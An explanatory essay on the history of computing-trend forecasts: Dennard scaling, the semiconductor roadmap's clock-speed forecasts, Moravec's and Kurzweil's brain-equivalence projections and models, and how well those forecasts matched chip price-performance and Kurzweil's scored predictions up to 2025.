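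The industry hadn't followed Dennard's rules very closely either. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that processors stayed at 5 volts while their features shrank from 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to half a micrometre in the mid-1990s. Chipmakers could do this because they switched to CMOS, a circuit design that used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. Voltage then fell in step with feature size for several generations. But because clock speeds rose more than the transistors alone could account for, power per unit of area still grew 30-fold in about twenty years.

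Then designers had to stop lowering the voltages. According to Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold voltage by 160 millivolts raises leakage about a hundredfold, so the threshold could not keep falling. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the circuit to be fast, so it stopped falling too. A circuit's switching power is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $f$ is the clock speed. If $V$ stays constant while $C$ falls and $f$ rises by a factor of $\kappa$, each circuit uses as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation.

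Designers stopped trying to raise the clock frequency, $f$. An Intel processor reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, and ten years later ordinary commercial processors had not reached twice that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). Transistors kept shrinking, and Intel brought out new generations in 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012, each with nearly twice as many transistors in the same area. It used the extra transistors largely to add processor cores that worked in parallel. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed using less power, if the software can divide the task between them.

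The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, extra transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This is true of chips whose clock speeds keep rising. If clock speeds stay constant, the formula gives an increase in heat per unit of area of 1.4 times per generation instead of two, and designers can offset some of that by switching off idle parts of the chip.

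Extrapolating the clock speeds of the 1990s produced poor forecasts. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected 30 GHz by 2010. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a joint forecast by the world's chip companies, was more cautious. The table gives its forecasts in GHz. The 1999 edition's figures come from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), and the 2001 edition's come from Kahng.

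| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 |
| 2013 | | 19.3 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 |

The clock-speed forecasts for 2004 were very accurate, but almost all those for later years were wrong. The 2001 authors knew that the old trend could not last. Kahng's slides rule out continued doubling every generation, and the forecast for 2010 assumes a doubling only about every three years. They had also raised the forecast for 2005 by a quarter, just before growth stopped. The 2007 edition restarted the forecast at 4.7 GHz, with growth of 8% a year, and by 2011 the authors had cut that rate to 4%.

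Engineers understood leakage long before it became critical. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* collects the evidence, from Dennard's own paper to the textbooks of the 1990s. Engineers could not tell whether somebody would find a way around the problem, though experience suggested that somebody would. They had been saying since 1977 that optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, was near its end, and the industry was still using it in 2014. One of the leakage problems was solved. Electrons were escaping through the ever thinner gate insulator, and in 2007 Intel launched chips with a new insulating material that could be thicker. The threshold problem had no such remedy. In 1974 engineers had a good causal model of what would eventually stop clock speeds from rising, but thirty years later they still could not use it to predict when that would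 happen.

### A line that companies steered by

The roadmap's forecasts also served as instructions to suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials, packaging and design software, which mostly come from different companies and must be ready at about the same time. More than 800 people from Japan, Taiwan, Korea, Europe and the United States contributed to the roadmap, and Kahng, who chaired the design group for the 2001 edition, describes its purpose as setting requirements for these suppliers. He lists "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among its tensions. A "red brick" was a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet, and Kahng's alternative definition is something that requires billions of dollars of research. He compares the roadmap to a car whose drivers had steered mostly by the rear-view mirror, with Moore's Law as their destination.

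The 28.8 GHz figure was partly a statement of what the industry would need and only partly a guess at what it would get. The miss therefore counts a little less against the forecasters, who also deserve less credit for the forecasts that came true.

The industry often ran ahead of its plan. The 1994 roadmap projected that feature sizes would shrink by 30% every three years, but companies achieved this every two. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year earlier than planned in the 1999 edition. Competition is a likely reason, since every company could see from the published schedule what its rivals were aiming for.

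Mollick found that competition kept the pace steady even before the roadmaps. In the late 1970s American companies tried to build their 64-kilobit memory chips with experimental techniques that would also work for the next generation, and nearly all of them ran late. In earlier years the whole generation of chips would have been delayed, because no one else could have supplied the market. But Japanese companies, which had just come out of a government-backed research programme, enlarged their existing 16-kilobit designs and got to market almost two years ahead. By 1983 they had three quarters of world memory sales. Companies that fell behind the usual pace lost their customers, as did those that delayed their next product to attempt too large a jump.

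Which companies kept up with Moore's Law depended partly on money. By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip, but it would have needed about $400 million of new facilities to become a significant producer. Intel left the memory business because nobody was making a profit in it, and the trend continued because other companies kept investing.

Sources disagree about whether Moore's Law itself drove any of this. Intel calls it "an operating principle and commitment rather than a force of nature", and the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tuomi thinks the industry grew as it did because of unusual economic conditions, above all a market that for long periods bought nearly everything chipmakers could produce, and that the law was a story people told about it afterwards. He is probably right about the early years. Moore told Mollick that he didn't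 think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast, and the memory manufacturers of 1980 already knew, without any law, that being late was expensive. By the 1990s, hundreds of engineers were writing the expected pace into a shared schedule, which makes Tuomi's view much harder to defend for that period.

A trend that people are working to maintain is weaker evidence that technology grows exponentially on its own. When progress lags, the companies can keep the trend going by hiring more engineers and building more expensive factories, and later studies of research spending found that this effort did grow. But the plan makes the trend a better guide to the next few years, because thousands of people have already committed money to making the forecast come true.

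An industry's commitment to a trend doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The same roadmap covered clock speed and transistor density, with the same companies and budgets behind both, but only density kept growing for many years after 2004.

### Where chips stand in the mid-2020s

Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's Law still defines it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Transistor counts alone can still be made to fit that trend. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. Doubling every two years from the 2,250 in Intel's 1971 processor gives 214 billion for 2024. Tuomi would object, with reason, that Blackwell is two large pieces of silicon joined to work as one, and that it's a different kind of processor from Intel's. Each piece alone has 104 billion transistors, which puts it about two years behind the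 trend.

Growth in density has slowed much more clearly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. The name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. TSMC advertises this generation as about 15% denser, for a typical mix of circuits, than the main version of its previous one, from 2023. Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, said in December 2023 that transistor counts were taking closer to three years to double.

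The cost part of the definition has held up worst. Moore's 1965 argument depended on each component getting cheaper as chips grew. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures in which the cost of a transistor had been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Clock speeds have risen slowly. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, less than a quarter of what the 2001 roadmap expected for 2016.

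Buyers of AI chips have nevertheless kept getting more for their money. Kurzweil would trace price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum buys, back to long before the first chip. Most AI runs on graphics processors. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI collected data on 470 of them released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. Their measure uses 32-bit numbers, and AI developers have gained more than that by moving to 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit arithmetic, which needs far fewer transistors for each calculation. Like the cleverness in Moore's table, this source of growth can run out, since a number cannot have fewer than one bit.

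## Moravec, Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns, 1988 to 2005

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the falling price of computing to forecast when machines would match the human brain. He estimated how much computing the brain does, then extended the trend in how much computing a fixed sum buys to find the year when it would buy that much. Kurzweil used much the same method and added a theory of why the trend should outlast Moore's Law.

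### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did some of the same work. He estimates that the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would have to run a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimates that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

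That last step is the weakest, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* Moravec calls it a "risky extrapolation". It assumes that every cubic centimetre of the brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a much lower estimate of one trillion instructions per second, because by Moravec's figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million).

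Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work that would have required about 3 trillion instructions per second on an ordinary computer, or a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with about one thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

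Errors in the brain estimate don't move the date very far. If price-performance doubles every year, an error by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. The doubling time matters more. Moravec found that it had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too weak, and the 20 doublings needed to close that gap would take 20 years at the newest pace, 30 at the pace of the 1980s and 40 at the post-war pace. Moravec expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030.

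### Did Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010?

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) had used a lower estimate for the brain, 10 trillion operations per second. His paper *The Universal Robot* equates this with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, a leading model of the 1980s. In the book, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky has cited the book as a forecast of human-level AI for 2010. Other readers put the forecast at about 2028, because the relevant part of the book is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years".

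The later date, 2028, is the better reading. Moravec expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer by 2010, but he didn't expect anyone to use it for this purpose. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he worked out when a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough and got 2020 or 2030. His 1998 paper gives the economic reason: nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Both explanations date from at least ten years after the book, but they agree with its heading. The 2028 date is also only for hardware. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines robots with human-like perception and movement working alongside people in half a century, or about 2038, and in *Rise of the Robots*, from 1999, he expected a machine with human intellectual abilities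 by 2040.

Moravec's earlier forecasts had been much bolder:

| When he made it | What it depended on | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | An effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | As much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | The price of ordinary computers continuing to fall | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | The same, with a brain estimate ten times higher | About 2030 |

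The forecasts of the 1970s depended on someone funding a huge AI project, and nobody did. Ordinary computers would get cheaper whether or not governments cared about AI, so Moravec no longer had to predict their decisions. Between his last two forecasts, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but the predicted date hardly changed because new data showed computer prices falling faster.

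Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily give AI researchers more of it. Moravec's 1998 paper reports that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs kept running at about a million instructions per second. Researchers used machines costing a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations a few years later, all about equally fast. Funding had fallen, and more research groups were sharing it. A forecaster in 1960 who correctly extended the trend in computing and assumed that AI programs would keep pace would have overestimated their speed in 1990 by a factor of 100,000.

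### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the price-performance of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law covers only the last. According to Kurzweil, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

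Kurzweil quotes an IBM scientist, Randy Isaac, who called Moore's Law "a set of industry expectations and goals". The older machines are useful evidence about this claim because the builders of relay and vacuum-tube machines had no shared roadmap, yet their machines also improved exponentially, though more slowly than chips. Forty-nine famous machines are a small and selective sample, but Moravec plotted about 150 computers and found a similar acceleration.

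Kurzweil explains this growth by the law of accelerating returns, in which tools from one round of progress speed up the next. His example is computer-aided design, and Moravec's paper has some evidence for it. As workstations replaced drafting boards, the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. Kurzweil adds that people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and he argues that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. He thinks the same law governs biological evolution, where DNA made it possible to record the results of evolutionary experiments.

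A common objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, which follows an S-curve. He forecast that Moore's Law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. Chipmakers were still making circuits denser in 2025, though slowly. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over as the sixth paradigm. In his view, technology as a whole draws on its own improving tools, human ingenuity and changing markets, so it wouldn't approach the physical limits of computing for a century or more.

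A chain of S-curves is exponential only if the replacements arrive on schedule. If each new technology has a limit 1,000 times higher than the one before, and a replacement comes every 20 years, performance doubles every two years on average. If each replacement takes 40 years, the doubling time is four years, and if the waits keep getting longer, growth is slower than exponential. Kurzweil's history of computing has only four replacements, which is a small sample for inferring a schedule.

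Moravec had a more concrete reason to expect new technologies to arrive in time. In the mid-1970s, engineers listed many reasons chips would soon stop improving. Laboratories had already found solutions to most of these problems, and companies paid to develop them once the old methods reached their limits. This account fits the history of transistor density well. But chipmakers had just as much reason to keep raising clock speeds after 2004, and they found no replacement for the voltage reductions that had made higher speeds possible.

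### The model and a mistake in its solution

Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model. $V$ is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

$$V = C_1W, \qquad W = C_2\int_0^t V\,dt$$

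Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C_1C_2W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = W_0\,e^{C_1C_2t}$$

where $W_0$ is the knowledge at the start. (Taken literally, the integral starts with no knowledge at all, and $W$ then stays at zero forever, so the model needs a starting stock.) This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

The doubling times in Kurzweil's data were getting shorter, so he added spending on computation, $N$. He assumed that it grows exponentially at some rate $g$, and that new knowledge depends on spending multiplied by computing power:

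$$N = N_0\,e^{gt}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2NV = C_1C_2N_0\,e^{gt}\,W$$

The essay then gives a wrong solution. Apart from constant factors, it has the form $(a^{bt})^{ct}$, which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. But raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals $a^{bct^2}$. The exponent contains the square of time, and the growth rate rises by an equal amount each year instead of an equal percentage. The correct solution of his equation is a true double exponential:

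$$W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{C_1C_2N_0}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right]$$

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's later book, has the correct form. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) still repeats the mistaken version with the squared exponent.

The two forms give different forecasts. Suppose computing power doubled every three years around 1930 and every year in 2000, so that the number of doublings per year tripled in 70 years. A double exponential requires that number to triple again by 2070, when computing power would double every four months. With the squared exponent, the number would rise only to 1.67 by 2070, and a doubling would take about seven months.

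A less obvious problem is that better computers don't raise the percentage growth rate of knowledge in the model. Dividing the equation by $W$ shows that this rate is $C_1C_2N$, which depends only on spending, and spending depends only on the date. Computers a billion times more powerful would add a billion times as much knowledge each year, but to a stock that was also a billion times larger. Better computers therefore keep growth exponential, and it is faster than exponential only because the model assumes that spending rises over time.

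Sandberg asks why spending shouldn't depend on knowledge, since better technology makes an economy richer and so able to spend more. If spending $N$ is proportional to knowledge $W$, the equation becomes $dW/dt \propto W^2$. Knowledge then grows hyperbolically, as in the doomsday equation, and reaches infinity at a finite date.

### The fitted formula

Kurzweil's dates didn't depend on the faulty solution. He fitted a true double exponential to the data for twentieth-century machines. If $S$ is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys in year $Y$, the formula is

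$$S = 10^{\,6\,\times\,3.4^{(Y-1900)/100}\,-\,11}$$

The table evaluates it for several years and compares it with the dates in the essay.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months | |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months | One human brain for $1,000 |
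| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 months | One human brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months | All human brains for $1,000 |
| 2059 | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 7 months | All human brains for one cent |

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. The formula reaches each of his levels before the end of the year he gives. He also writes that imitating a network of neurons needs only simple calculations, which specialised hardware could do at least 100 times more cheaply, and that his figures from 2000 onwards assume this saving. But the formula gives his dates without that adjustment, so it's unclear where he applied it.

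Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, but this moves the date by only seven years. With Moravec's 100 trillion, the same curve would reach one brain per $1,000 in 2016 instead of 2023. The 2005 appendix lowers the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and keeps the 2023 date. It also estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹, which the curve reaches in 2031.

An error in the growth rate would matter far more, because Kurzweil extended the curve through so many doublings. His formula gives about 48 doublings between 1900 and 2000, and about 73 more by 2059, when computing power equal to that of all human brains would cost one cent. The price-performance of graphics processors later doubled only about every two and a half years, compared with every 11 to 14 months on his curve.

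The formula is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. The fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year, so spending should have roughly doubled between 1945 and 2005. But Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a computer industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue. Spending therefore rose far more than the growth rate did. A likely explanation is that each improvement took more work than the last, but the model has no term for this.

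Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would require the right software as well as powerful hardware. He expected researchers to find that software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. His 2005 book forecast sufficiently powerful supercomputers by 2010, usable software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s.

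The best-known date in *The Singularity Is Near* is 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, a period of technological change so rapid that it would transform human life. The research group AI Impacts concludes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he got this date mostly by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. In one step, he projects that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, but the formula in the book's appendix gives roughly a hundred times more.

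### A century of progress in an hour

Kurzweil claims in his essay that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, a hundred years of progress at the year-2000 rate would take 30 years, and the whole twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years' worth. Kurzweil gives figures of 25 years and 20,000 years, probably because he thinks the doubling is itself speeding up.

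He then imagines a thousand scientists who have improved their own minds with technology. If they thought a thousand times faster than people do, they would experience each year as a millennium. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

These scientists don't seem to affect Kurzweil's forecasts for computing. Price-performance was doubling about once a year when he wrote, and his forecasts for 2049 and 2059 imply about 17 doublings in the decade between them, or one every seven months. He expected a $1,000 machine to match all human brains together by 2049, yet he had computers improving only about twice as fast then as in 2000, when human engineers designed them.

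Kurzweil's model has no way for faster thinkers to raise the growth rate, probably because he fitted his curve to a century in which humans did the research. Yudkowsky later challenged him on this point. One could defend Kurzweil by arguing that factories take time to build however fast their designers think, but he doesn't make that argument in the essay, and it would also count against the claim of a century of progress in an hour.

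Moravec had tried to model such a change two years earlier. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each equal step in knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so that $V = e^W$ in suitable units. When a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, $W = t$ and $V = e^t$, an ordinary Moore's Law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and

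$$\frac{dW}{dt} = V = e^W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{T-t}$$

This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at time $T$. Moravec also combined the two cases, so that both people and computers contribute. Sandberg explains that knowledge then grows steadily for a long time, while computers add almost nothing, and shoots up near the end. Early data would fit Moore's Law well and show no sign of the later surge. Moravec considered his first assumption too optimistic, but knowledge also reached infinity under several weaker versions.

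Kurzweil rejected such equations because infinite knowledge seemed impossible in a universe with finite matter and energy. In the 2005 appendix he proposed a milder feedback based on the value of networks. Each user of a network gains something from every new member, but less than proportionally. He argued that the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the network's size, and applied the same rule to knowledge:

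$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W + W\ln W$$

Starting from $W = 1$, the solution is $W = \exp(e^t-1)$, a double exponential that stays finite. In this version, growth in knowledge speeds up further growth, so the acceleration doesn't depend on spending rising over time. But Kurzweil gives no evidence that knowledge helps researchers the way a network benefits its users, and the result depends heavily on the exact rule. Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm makes $W$ reach infinity at a finite date.

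Sandberg also disagrees that an equation should be rejected because it predicts an impossible infinity. Such an equation can describe growth well up to a point and then fail when another process takes over, as the doomsday equation did.

### The milestones chart

*The Singularity Is Near* supports the law with a chart of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, Kurzweil plots how many years ago it happened and how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, and the web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line, and Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating together for billions of years.

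An obvious worry is that Kurzweil picked the events. He answered it with a second chart that combines fifteen lists, including ones from Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more, but they follow the same line. He added a third chart by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events from thirteen lists into 28 milestones.

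This answer doesn't help if all the list makers share a bias. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, argues that people find recent events more interesting than distant ones. A writer today might reduce the sixteenth century to the Reformation but list radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet separately. Someone living in 1600 would have found just as many important events in the century before.

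The post then shows how this habit produces the straight line. Suppose somebody wants a list that covers all of history and includes recent events, and so chooses one event for each power of ten:

| Years before the present | Years until the next event |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | |

With one event at each power of ten years before the present, the gap to the next event is always 90% of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the events are. Choosing two or five events for each power of ten also gives a straight line, but lower on the chart. Real acceleration could produce such a line too, so the objection doesn't prove that history hasn't accelerated, but it makes the chart poor evidence that it has.

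The apparent acceleration in Sagan's list may come from its format. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, prints the resulting dates and suspects that Sagan was filling in his calendar unit by unit. Between 570 and 41 million years ago, almost every gap on the list is about 40 million years. Over the last 5,000 years, nearly every gap is 400 to 500 years. History doesn't accelerate within either stretch, but it seems to speed up when Sagan switches from days to seconds.

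The lists also have the least data on the twentieth century, the period that matters most to a forecaster. Modis writes that, apart from his own, only Sagan's list covers it, and that he made his own partly to fill this gap. Modis made two of the fifteen lists in Kurzweil's chart.

The blogger had earlier offered another explanation for the acceleration over the last two thousand years, which is that more people make more breakthroughs. If every billion people make about two breakthroughs per century, the pace increases simply because the population grows. On this account, the acceleration would end when population growth does.

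Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended Kurzweil's first chart to the month before publication and found that revolutionary inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that one can't validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes. He had drawn it only to show that progress had accelerated in the past. A forecast needs an ordinary time axis, like the one in his chart of how quickly the public adopted technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone.

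He was right about the axes. The straight line means that the gaps between events are proportional to how long ago they happened, so the pace of events becomes infinite on the date the chart is drawn, whether that is 1600 or 2005. The chart therefore also doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that progress doubles every decade. If progress doubled every decade, events a hundred years ago would have been about 500 times further apart than events ten years ago, but on the straight line they are only ten times further apart.

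Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. He assumed that they were all equally important, and that the shorter the gap before the next milestone, the more complexity a milestone had added. An S-curve with a turning point around 1990 fitted his estimates somewhat better than an exponential. He preferred the S-curve partly because he calculated that, on an exponential, all future milestones would occur within the next 26 years, which he found absurd.

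Modis updated *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* with twenty more years of data and reported that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The S-curve predicted the next milestone around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI, which arrived several years before that date, as a milestone comparable to the internet, and expects the next one between 2050 and 2052.

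## How Kurzweil's curve and dated predictions held up, 2005 to 2026

Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 at the start of 2023, and 10¹⁷ by late 2025. Real chips fell short of the second figure by a factor of several hundred.

### The curve against real chips

Epoch AI estimates the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, to compare chips that use different number formats. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, in 2025 prices. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or half as many on 16-bit numbers.

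| What $1,000 bought in late 2025 | Operations per second | Shortfall from 10¹⁷ | When the formula passed this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,100 times | 2016 |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 570 times | 2017 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 220 times | 2018 |

The chips were thus 2.3 to 3.1 powers of ten below the curve, or roughly seven to nine and a half years behind it. American prices have nearly doubled since 2000, but adjusting for inflation narrows the gap by only about a year. Other choices favour the chips. Epoch AI uses their peak speeds and leaves out the rest of the computer, whereas Kurzweil plotted whole machines. Its price for the TPU is what Google pays to have it made. The 8-bit format is also fair to Kurzweil, because AI chips specialise in the simple neural calculations that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed.

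The delay is longer if measured by when chips will reach the formula's level for late 2025, which was 10¹⁷ operations per second for $1,000. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. At that rate, chips will reach that level in about 2041. They will reach Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, in about 2037 instead of 2023. Moravec's forecast of brain-level home computers before 2030 looks much better. $1,000 worth of AI chip already exceeds his 100 trillion instructions per second, although an 8-bit multiplication does less work than the instructions he had in mind.

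Kurzweil's own later data also fall below his formula. The chart he presented around the time of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, starts in 1939 with 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar. It ends in 2023 with a Google computer at 130 billion, he says in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, about one-eightieth of what the formula gives for that year. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he adds a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion, which is still less than one-twentieth of the formula's value for 2023.

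Kurzweil told Science Friday that this graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In 2001 he had stressed that the line bent upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. The newer series covers 54 doublings, an average of one every 19 months, while the formula gave a doubling time of 11 months by 2023. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the newer series doesn't show the second exponential, the shrinking doubling time that made Kurzweil's dates so early.

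Studies of shorter periods don't find it either. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar, for hardware near the top of the market for value, doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017. Growth since 2023 has been faster but uneven. Epoch AI's measure rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an estimate of the current pace depends heavily on its start date. The shortfall is clearer over nine years. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100, from 2016, whereas the formula gives an increase of more than 800 times.

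The double exponential still has defenders. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 blog post, argues that studies of doubling times over short periods capture only one technology, such as the graphics processor, climbing its own S-curve. The post adds a $270 graphics card to Kurzweil's graph, finds it essentially on trend, and suggests that price-performance could rise a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under an ordinary exponential. Yet the card's price-performance is more than 100 times below the value given by the 2001 formula, a gap that is easy to miss on a graph covering over twenty powers of ten. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the formula's value rises about eightfold, while Epoch AI's measure rose 2.5-fold.

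Supercomputers kept closer to Kurzweil's schedule. He expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010. The fastest machine in November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 × 10¹⁵, and Tianhe-2 exceeded his figure in 2013. A government that wants a faster machine can buy more chips, so this forecast depended on budgets as well as price-performance.

### Scores from 86% down to 7%

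Most people know Kurzweil for his predictions about daily life. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has long lists of them for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought was close enough because the book gave predictions by decade.

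For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers answered his appeal, and a separate group took part through Youtopia, a website that gave people points for good deeds. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

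The lowest score comes from a 2022 review of 59 predictions for various years, taken from a list on Wikipedia. The reviewer gave credit only if a prediction was true as written.

| Scoring | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86%, including "essentially correct" | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42%, including "weakly true" | 46%, including "weakly false" |
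| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| The 2022 review | 59 for various years | 7% | 93% |

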